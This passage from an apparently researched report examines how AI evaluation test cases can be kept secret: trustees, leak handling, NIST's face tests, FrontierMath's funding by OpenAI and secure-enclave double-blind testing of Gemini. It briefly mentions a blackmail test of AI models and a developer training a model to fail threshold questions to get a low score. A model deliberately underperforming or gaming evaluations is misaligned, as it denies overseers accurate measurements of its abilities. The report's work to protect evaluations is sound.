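The trustee cannot fully check the first of these terms, as with other no-retention promises. Trask and colleagues point out that even with strict contracts, the evaluator must trust that the cases will not reach a later training run. A right to inspect helps with accidents, such as a logging setting that someone forgot to change, but it is less useful against a developer that wants to hide a copy.

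McGregor and Hostetler propose a similar separation of staff within companies. They divide the people who build an AI product into four teams and insist that the engineering team not see the data used for the final check. They argue that if the people who prepare that data also build the product, it is hard to tell whether the data is still secret, and high scores may be misleading.

The separation is hard to maintain in safety work because the people who study the bad behaviour a test reveals are often the ones who know how to write training examples to correct it. Anthropic's training on scenarios similar to its blackmail test shows how such examples can make the test less informative. McGregor and Hostetler propose giving engineers a proxy, a practice set that someone builds from the product's written requirements without looking at the secret test. Engineers can use the proxy as often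 as they like. If the model improves on the proxy but not on the secret cases, it has probably learned something too narrow.

Developers may object that secrecy makes the test worse. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator might then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think its independence may be worth the extra work.

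### The run, the result and a leak

Before the run, the developer names one frozen version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary identification number, so that readers can tell whether two reports concern the same version without learning how the model works. The trustee's software then sends the 100 logs to that version and records the replies.

A trustee can also ease one half of the mutual privacy problem, which is that the developer wants assurance about what the evaluator is doing. The trustee can see both the plan and the cases, so it can confirm to the developer that the test contains only harmless questions about sign-in logs, without revealing any of the questions.

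If the developer hosts the model, the trustee records 100 exposures in its register, one for each log. It does this even if the developer has promised to keep nothing, because the trustee may later learn that the developer kept something.

The model gets 66 of the 100 logs right. The institute receives the total and the 95% interval, which runs from about 56% to 75%. Kalkar and colleagues propose that different readers see different amounts of a report, and a trustee could follow the same principle:

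- The trustee keeps the full record, including every reply and how it was scored.
- The institute and the developer receive the total, the interval and a general description of the errors.
- The public receives the score, the model's identification number, the conditions of the run and anything the institute could not test.

The public statement should also separate the tests in the original plan from any the evaluator added later. If the developer refused some of the access the plan called for, the institute could report that it had too little evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid outcome, so that a developer cannot improve its result by withholding information.

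The developer may dispute the score but cannot check the answer key, so the trustee needs somebody else to do it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original test. The panel could read the disputed cases and correct any mistakes without revealing the cases to the developer.

Four months later, an engineer at the developer discovers that a debugging tool kept the prompts for 30 days. The developer tells the trustee, which checks its register and finds that all 100 logs went through that tool. The trustee immediately stops using these cases on the developer's later models, and informs the university group and every evaluator that has used them. The published score of 66% still stands, because the model gave its answers before anyone could train on the stored copies. Scores for other developers' models also stand unless the copies spread beyond this developer.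 The incident report states who could open the stored prompts, whether any reached a training set, and which of these facts nobody could establish.

The trustee then has to decide on a penalty. PeerBench participants can lose their deposits for misconduct, and Kalkar and colleagues would take away the licence of an evaluator that mishandled a company's secrets. But heavy penalties for accidental leaks could discourage developers from looking for them. Cursor and the Soofi team disclosed their mistakes, and a trustee would want others to do the same. It could charge developers that promptly report a leak only the cost of replacing the cases, and suspend those that conceal one.

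### A single point of failure

A trustee that holds everyone's secret cases is an attractive target for thieves, and one breach could spoil all of them. In the earlier example, ten organisations each had a copy of one shared test, and an average of about 1.8 organisations a year lost the test to a leak. If only a trustee held the cases and had the same 2% chance of a leak as each organisation, the average would fall to 0.2. The trustee would be safer than ten copies as long as its chance of a leak stayed below about 18%.

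Ten separate tests would do equally well on average but would rarely all leak in the same year. The trustee might also face more attacks than any one of the ten would, so 2% may be too low. The calculation covers only leaks from storage, not leaks from a developer's computers during a test.

Splitting the test cases between two independent holders would make it less likely that all of them leak. If each holder has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that both halves leak that year falls to 0.04%. The chance that at least one half leaks rises to about 4%, and the expected number of leaked cases stays the same. But evaluators could keep using the other half after a leak, and a gap between a model's scores on the two halves might help reveal the leak.

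The trustee might also be dishonest or careless. It could show inspectors only its best cases, or replace a faulty case after someone complained. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The trustee would register a cryptographic commitment to its cases, like the hash at deposit, with several independent servers. A random draw that no single party controls would then select the cases for inspection. This fixes the collection before anyone knows which cases inspectors will see. It does not show that the collection was complete or suitable, and it cannot force the trustee to hand over the selected cases.

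A single trustee could also make testing too uniform. Thurnherr warns that safety institutes could create a research "monoculture" if they share so much that they stop checking one another's methods. Several smaller trustees with common rules would reduce this risk, though each would need its own security and staff.

### Capture by funders

One of McGregor and Hostetler's examples shows how a funder could gain influence. An invented company that makes software for screening job applicants pays an auditor extra to become the evaluation authority for the whole market. Other companies adopt the auditor's standard, and the first company gains a lead because it was there first. McGregor and Hostetler present this as a reward for good practice, but it also gives one developer a chance to shape the test that its rivals will have to take.

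Secrecy makes such influence harder to see. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models how a benchmark's validity changes over time. In its model, a private benchmark is vulnerable to capture if it lacks independence or open procedures, so it recommends keeping the items secret and publishing the procedures. This follows from the model's assumptions rather than from a count of real cases, but the reasoning seems sound. Outsiders who cannot read the questions can still check who chose them, who paid and how the scoring works.

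In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a pooled fund so that AI companies would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. They compare today's arrangement, in which companies select and pay their own evaluators, to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under the proposal, the law would require AI companies to pay fees into the fund based on the work involved, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications.

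The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Other parts of the fund would cover ordinary evaluations, shared methods and training, public reports and administration.

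The same fund could support a trustee, but it would need another account because Kalkar and colleagues do not set aside money for storing secret tests over many years. Their closest item offers time-limited grants for shared methods, which are poorly suited to a trustee that has to protect dangerous cases even after retiring them.

The proposal also depends on legislation. California passed a law in September 2026 that sets up a licence for verification organisations, but does not require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Without compulsory fees, a trustee would depend on voluntary payments, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into a trust that it cannot revoke. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before a contract ends.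 These terms protect the money Meta has already paid, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

Influence can come from job moves as well as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and the AI industry. It also calls for a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Cooling-off periods would be especially important for a trustee, because an employee who leaves for a developer may remember the test cases they have read. The period should last until the trustee has retired those cases.

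### Cost

A trustee's computing costs could be modest if it mainly ran short question-and-answer tests, but staff and security would probably cost more. Arcadia Impact's staffing estimate for Inspect Evals, £360,000 a year or about £4,000 per evaluation, gives a rough lower bound. Because those evaluations are public, the estimate excludes secure computers, background checks and inspections. Even at ten times the estimate, a trustee would cost £3.6 million a year, compared with the roughly $22 million a year that Meta initially put into the Oversight Board's trust.

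High fees could exclude universities and small developers. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest submission fees, with public money to help academic groups take part. Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale. A trustee that relied heavily on per-run fees would have a reason to approve more runs, even though each run makes the test cases less secret. Annual fees that did not depend on the number of runs would avoid this.

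### Contributors' loss of control

A contributor may reasonably hesitate to hand over cases that took hundreds of hours to write, because the trustee might let a careless evaluator use them or keep using them after they are outdated. In a data trust, members deal with this by agreeing on the terms before the trustee takes charge. Rajore and colleagues' platform gives test owners more control, since they have to agree to each evaluation. PeerBench lets contributors run their own tests, but users of the rankings then have to trust many contributors instead of one trustee.

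Giving contributors more control can make results less comparable. Suppose an AI company deposits coding tasks and may refuse individual runs. It could allow tests of models that it expects to do badly and refuse tests of its strongest rival's models. To prevent this, the trustee could let contributors withdraw their cases from all future tests, but not just from tests of one developer's models. Withdrawal would not erase earlier results. If a contributor and the trustee disagreed about whether a use was within the agreed terms, they could take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for disputes between evaluators and companies.

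The trustee would also have to leave out a company's own cases when scoring that company's models, because the company has already seen the answers and may have written the tasks around what its model does well.

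## Organisations that already hold secret tests, and their conflicts of interest

No organisation does everything a trustee would do, but several already keep tests secret from the companies whose products they test. Their experience shows which parts of the job are practical, and how a holder can come to depend on money, data or model access from the companies it tests.

### NIST's face recognition tests

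NIST has held secret tests the longest. According to Truong and colleagues, every company's software in its 2006 Face Recognition Vendor Test ran on the same photographs, which none of the companies could see. NIST often keeps such data secret even after a test is over. It now runs the tests continuously. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the main one, which measures how well software can tell whether two photographs show the same person, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

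A developer connects its face recognition software to NIST's published interface, runs a validation package, then encrypts the software and sends it to NIST, which tests it on NIST computers. The test photographs never leave NIST, and NIST treats the software as a black box, so the developer's methods stay private too. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) also describes the tests as free and open to developers worldwide.

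NIST and the face recognition developer can both keep their secrets without special hardware because the developer is willing to hand over a working copy of its product. Developers of leading language models are generally unwilling to do this. Face recognition companies have a commercial reason to agree, since many public and private buyers expect or require a NIST result, as Biometric Update explains. NIST's record therefore shows that a government body can run secret tests for two decades when customers insist on them, but it is much weaker evidence that developers would cooperate without that pressure.

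NIST also sets a query budget, which in most tracks allows a developer one submission every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the limit saves computing resources and slows developers from tuning their software to the test data. At that rate, a developer would need more than eight years to collect 27 scores, the number of private versions Meta had on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which covers searches of large photo collections, bars anonymous entry and has NIST publish results under the developer's name, so a developer cannot hide a bad score.

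Some of NIST's tests have had looser rules. In *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers received report cards after the first phase and had about two months to submit again. In 2016 NIST allowed anonymous entries in a test that it planned to run only on images relevant to child exploitation. A secret test was probably the only practical option, since NIST could hardly have sent such images to companies.

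The known failures are interruptions rather than leaks. NIST suspended its face and iris tests in August 2025 for a system upgrade and resumed them in September, after just over a month, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume*. Every developer had to wait because no other organisation held the tests. An unnoticed leak is possible, but it would have had to come through staff, theft or the scores themselves. The data can't leak through developers' logs, the main worry with closed language models, because it stays with the tester.

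### AITE

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a similar programme for AI models in general. NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant in its road map. Data providers submit a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them in the order they arrive, using the submitted datasets. NIST publishes each score with the model's name and a measure of uncertainty.

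The programme started with three tests, in which the model receives text and an image and replies in text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), another has 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising emergencies in public safety images. None of them covers dangerous abilities or long tasks with tools.

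AITE launched with results from one model, which NIST lists only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. These results show that the scoring works, but not that developers of leading closed models would submit them for testing. Participation is voluntary, and buyers do not yet expect an AITE score the way they expect a score for face recognition.

In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. However, the road map lists adequate security for operational data of this kind as an aim for the finished programme. NIST also warns against assuming that models will perform similarly on new data and tasks. In the early phases, it will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, so the first tests may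 not be the most important.

### Contributors who also build models

AITE is open to anyone who accepts its rules, so one company could supply both a dataset and a model. A working group on AI in health, set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), had to plan for this. It wanted a secret test set for each of many medical uses, such as diagnosis or deciding which patients to treat first.

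ITU's *Data requirements* (2023) sets conditions for data that hospitals, companies and others offer to the group. Contributors must state who has seen the data, who will see it in future, where it is stored and how they keep it secret. An independent expert must check the labels (the correct answers). Contributors must also declare conflicts of interest and describe how they collected the data, in enough detail for another institution to collect more.

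These conditions do not remove the main difficulty, which ITU presents as three dilemmas. Testing a company's AI on data the company donated is invalid. If the group excludes donors from testing, fewer companies will donate. If it tests each company only on the others' data, a company may donate the most difficult or worst-labelled cases it can.

Suppose three companies donate 100 cases each, and each company's model is tested only on the 200 cases from the other two. Each model gets 80% of correctly labelled cases right. If one company puts wrong answers on 20 of its cases, its rivals' models are marked wrong on all 20, so each scores 144 out of 200, or 72%. That company's own model still scores 80%. One remedy is to compare any two models only on cases that neither company donated. Bad labels from the third company would then affect both models, though not always equally. But each comparison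 would use only 100 cases, and with two donors there would be no cases left.

The ITU document still describes the benchmarking framework in the future tense and reports no test results. It is useful evidence of the problems a shared library will face, but it doesn't show that the health group had a secret test set in use.

MLCommons, the industry group, has tried a different arrangement for medical data. Trask and colleagues report that on its MedPerf platform, the data stays at the institution that holds it, and the evaluation runs there. Hospitals therefore don't have to trust a central custodian with patients' records. But checking labels across the whole collection is harder, so bad donations remain a problem.

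AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, tests whether a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others private for official tests. Its members include AI companies, so some of the benchmark's supporters also want good results on it. MLCommons also exposes the private prompts whenever it sends them to a closed model through an ordinary API. MLCommons has taken part in a pilot that tested a Google model without showing Google the prompts.

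### Scale AI's private leaderboards

Scale AI, a commercial company, runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on skills such as coding and mathematics using unpublished questions that experts write and review. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI blocks models that may have seen the prompts through an API. If Scale AI applied this rule strictly, it could test each developer's models only once with the same questions, and would need new ones to rank that developer's next model.

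Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers. An expert who writes both test questions for the leaderboard and training examples for a client may produce similar tasks for each without copying anything. The client's model would then have an advantage that a search for leaked questions would not detect. Human graders could also bias the results if they favour the style of answer taught by their own training examples. Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, develops its own models and so has an interest in the rankings.

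Truong and colleagues do not measure how much clients gain, and the argument doesn't prove that they gain anything. But the MuSR experiment suggests that practice on similar questions can raise scores considerably. Scale AI could reduce the risk by keeping the people who write tests away from client work, and Truong and colleagues mention plans for outside review. Outsiders currently have to trust Scale AI because they can't read the questions or repeat the test.

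### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, sold part of its control over a secret test to one of the companies it was testing. The test, FrontierMath, is a collection of original, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped make it, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

In January 2025, a contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and that Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. Many people had taken these precautions to mean that no AI company would see the problems, except perhaps in its own API logs.

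OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI describes the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the funder. It asked before the November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

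OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Neither organisation explained who had access to the data until after the contractor's post, about a month later.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, then apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The contract was only part of the reason contributors didn't know. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had been free to tell them an AI company was paying, but had told only some of them.

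Besiroglu also disclosed a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several commenters wanted it in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it, and because developers often don't notice what they are training on.

Others pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems would not rule out other uses. OpenAI could still score experimental models on them as often as it liked and keep the version that did best. If 27 versions each had a true success rate of 50% and their scores varied independently, the best score on 237 problems would exceed that rate by about 6.5 points through luck alone. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose a model this way, but no other developer had the opportunity to do so.

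### The held-out set

The held-out set was supposed to settle such doubts. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI's figure for o3 but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

A few days later Epoch AI announced that the set would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer calls this safeguard an illusion, because if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay others to do the same. Glazer had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer replies that in a race to dominate a market, a false claim can benefit a company even if the truth comes out later.

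Romer is right about the design, because OpenAI had the money and the motive to work out the answers. The later scores are only limited evidence about whether it did so.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how many of the private questions and solutions OpenAI had. The original collection, Tiers 1–3, had 290 private problems, and OpenAI had all the questions and 237 of the solutions. Tier 4, a harder set from 2025, had 48 private problems, and OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely, which answers Romer's objection for that set.

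| Private problems | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −5 to 25, which is compatible with no advantage or a large one. Even a precise comparison would have shown only whether having the solutions helped, because OpenAI had seen all the questions. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. A difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

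An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, five of which were among the 20 held out. Together, the Tier 4 results make it unlikely that OpenAI's access was the main reason for its high scores on that tier, but they don't show whether access helped o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's own runs of o3. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

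Epoch AI has been more open about later arrangements. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and published the score, which was 2% on Tier 4. To protect the problems, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers instead of DeepSeek's own, which was possible only because the model's weights are public. Those servers failed so often that Epoch AI used only 100 of the 290 problems, making the score less precise.

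### FrontierMath's errors and its position now

Secrecy also made it harder to find mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people had checked them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. The corrected version came out 19 months after the benchmark was first announced.

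OpenAI had noticed the errors before the audit began, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). So a developer with privileged access helped improve the test. But a developer has more reason to report errors that lower its own model's score than errors that raise it. An independent reviewer with the same access would not have that bias, and could have started reviewing the test before any company published a score.

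When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. The score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that are still private. If so, the model also solved nearly all of any problems that Epoch AI was still holding out, so OpenAI's access cannot explain much of the result. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but the benchmark can no longer separate the best models, regardless of who has seen the problems.

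Epoch AI has changed both the funding and the design of its newer mathematics tests. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* presents one funded by a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Its questions are public, and nobody knew the answers when it was released, so there was no answer key to leak. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, so it still takes money from companies it may test. But it has committed to offering access to everyone on the same terms, so no company gets a private advantage. Another test asks for computer-checked proofs of 68 open conjectures, of which GPT-6 Astra had solved two by September. This design suits mathematics because a program can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. It would not work for the sign-in logs, whose author has to know which account the intruder took over.

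### Government institutes and classified tests

Government institutes don't depend on developers for funding, but they usually need a developer's consent to test its models. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, and has evaluated more than 30 models, according to an article for the think tank CEPA. It cannot force a company to take part or to act on its findings. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the article, and the institute tests Google's models, so the article's praise for the institute deserves some caution.

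The institute can work quickly. It published a warning about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week. It also found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. These results show that the institute tests well, but they are weak evidence that it keeps its test questions secret. An institute can find serious faults even if the developer keeps the questions in its logs, and the damage from that would appear only in later models' scores.

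The United States has gone further towards secrecy. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The agencies had until 1 August, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides with other agencies which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST only advises, through the Secretary of Commerce, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. The government asks developers of covered models to give it and selected private partners access for 30 days before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that this early access is voluntary, but that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight.

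Classification protects a test well against careless or dishonest staff, since readers need a security clearance and can go to prison for disclosing what they read. Closed models are still hard to test, because the agencies could not send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server. They would presumably need a copy of the model on a classified system, or a developer with cleared staff and suitable computers.

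If scoring above a threshold on a test brings extra scrutiny, a developer may prefer a low score, and could get one by training the model to refuse or fail similar questions. Classifying the test makes this harder because the developer knows less about the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. CEPA's article reports that other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

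### Comparing the holders

| Holder | Independence | Security | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face tests (government) | No commercial stake; free to enter | Data stays at NIST | Usually one entry every four months | More than 350 algorithms in the main test |
| UK AISI (government) | Needs companies' consent | Strict rules for staff, but questions can reach developers | Within a week in one case | More than 30 models |
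| Epoch AI, for FrontierMath (non-profit) | OpenAI paid and owns the core problems | OpenAI has many of the problems; others are held out | Sometimes tests before release | Many developers, one subject |
| Scale AI (commercial) | Sells training data to developers | Unpublished questions; blocks models that may have seen them | Irregular updates | Several skills, including coding and mathematics |

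NIST's face tests have the best record on independence. Developers pay nothing, and they know before they enter that NIST will publish the result. AITE and the classified programme can rely partly on the reputation of NIST or the government, but neither has a comparable record yet. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale AI as moderate, partly because one is a government agency and the other is a company.

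Outsiders must rely mostly on reputation to judge any holder's security, because a holder can describe its locks and access rules but outsiders rarely see whether staff follow them. Experience with human exams is only partly reassuring. The College Board, the non-profit that runs the American SAT exam, also keeps its questions confidential, but a student remembers a few of them afterwards, while a developer that hosts a model can receive the full text of every question.

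UK AISI's week with Claude Mythos is only one example of speed, and a faster holder is not always better, because NIST's four-month wait is a deliberate protection. Coverage is harder to compare. NIST tests hundreds of products on a narrow task, and no holder discussed here combines that reach with tests of dangerous abilities.

Epoch AI lost some of its reputation over FrontierMath, but it now offers better evidence than most holders because it publishes which problems OpenAI has and how OpenAI's models do on the rest. Scale AI could do something similar by publishing separate average scores for developers that buy its training data and developers that don't. This comparison would be imperfect because Scale AI's customers may also be the companies with the best models. It would be more informative if a developer's scores jumped on Scale AI's tests, but not on anyone else's, soon after it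 became a customer.

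## Testing without showing the cases

Developers of leading language models will not hand over their products for testing as face recognition companies do, but developers and evaluators can instead use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test cases, and only the result comes out. Cryptographers have also proposed ways to hide parts of a test without special hardware.

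### How a secure enclave works

A customer who rents a cloud computer normally has to trust the company that owns it. The company could read the customer's data while a program is using it, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave guards against both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. According to NVIDIA, no software on its Blackwell graphics processors can read the signing key.

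When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to offer it, blocks outside access to a region of its memory and encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the main processor.

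Encryption would be of little use if the software inside the enclave sent the data out, so users need to know what that software is. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains all the hashes. The attestation also contains a new public key that belongs only to this enclave, so a user who encrypts data with that key knows that only this enclave can decrypt it. Finally, it includes a random number supplied by the user, which shows that nobody has substituted an old attestation.

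A hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. The developers can solve this by publishing the code in a form that produces the same file every time somebody builds it. An outsider can then build the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. Not every user has to do this, because one independent person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

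Each user sends data only if every hash matches the expected value. On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in remotely and change the program after users have checked it. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen. Its applications can send out only what the users have agreed to.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which writes the lowest layers of software and keeps their code private. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees, but a flaw in the chip could let someone break them without collusion. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret of an AMD server chip using only software. Other attacks, disclosed in 2025, require somebody to attach a device to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centres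 resist these better, but that helps an evaluator only if the developer doesn't employ the guards.

### From one user to two

The protections described so far hide a single customer's data from the cloud company. Secret tests also require protecting two users from each other. Trask and colleagues introduce the idea with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them starts it in an enclave, both check the attestation, and each sends in their balance.

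Unlike the millionaires, who can read the whole program, the two sides in an AI test may not want to show each other all their code. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the test is about. Trask and colleagues propose that each side may hide some lines, as long as those lines can only calculate. Even a secret model design consists of elementary operations supplied by public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code will not copy the test cases, without learning how the model works.

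The full procedure runs on PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test cases and the scoring code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side starts an enclave, perhaps on a commercial cloud, and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
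3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. The two sides can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its code, with any secret lines hidden, and its real model or test cases.
6. Each side reads the other's code, confirms that the hidden lines have passed the check, and gives its approval.
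7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed on. It then shuts down.

For the university group's sign-in logs, the 100 published samples could serve as the mock test in step 4. From them, the developer would learn the format of the logs but nothing the group had not already made public. The 100 secret logs would enter the enclave only in step 5.

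### The Gemini pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had let outsiders run a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps private. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer cannot see the test cases and the evaluator cannot see the weights.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test. It used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for harmful answers. The prompts include requests for help with cyberattacks, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and also cover hate speech and self-harm. Outside suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not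 share them widely even within its working groups.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. The full replies therefore left the enclave, but only AVERI could read them. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

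The AVERI test ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where its own software ran the model.

Trask and colleagues report neither the model's scores nor the number of prompts. Their paper is good evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree on such a test and complete it, but it does not show whether they could do the same for long tasks in which a model uses tools. Those tasks would be harder to run, because either the tools would have to move into the enclave too or the enclave would need a connection to the outside. The results might also differ from what customers see if the commercial service adds filters that the enclave version lacks.

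### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper by Trask and colleagues is more cautious and describes several gaps between the design and what the pilot achieved.

The most important shortfall was in the check on hidden code. Gemini normally runs on Google's own software libraries, and replacing every proprietary part with open code would have taken too much engineering for this project. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only permitted operations. Because a model has to receive its prompts in readable form, uninspected Google code ran in the same enclave as the readable prompts. The rest of the enclave's software still limited what could leave, but step 6 gave AVERI less assurance than intended.

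AVERI also could not fully check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. However, each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who built the system from the same source would get a different file.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google had therefore developed the model, owned the machine and vouched for the enclave. The argument about collusion works best when the cloud company has no interest in the data, but here the cloud company was the one that was not supposed to see the prompts. This also weakens the protection against physical attacks, since the guards at the data centre worked for Google.

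Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and a company that sells secure computing would risk a lot by doing so. The pilot also protects against accidental copying much better than an ordinary API, because the prompts never passed through the systems where developers usually log them. A different company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation would clearly improve protection against deliberate copying.

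### Models too large for one machine

The pilot's GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes one byte, it can hold fewer than 80 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

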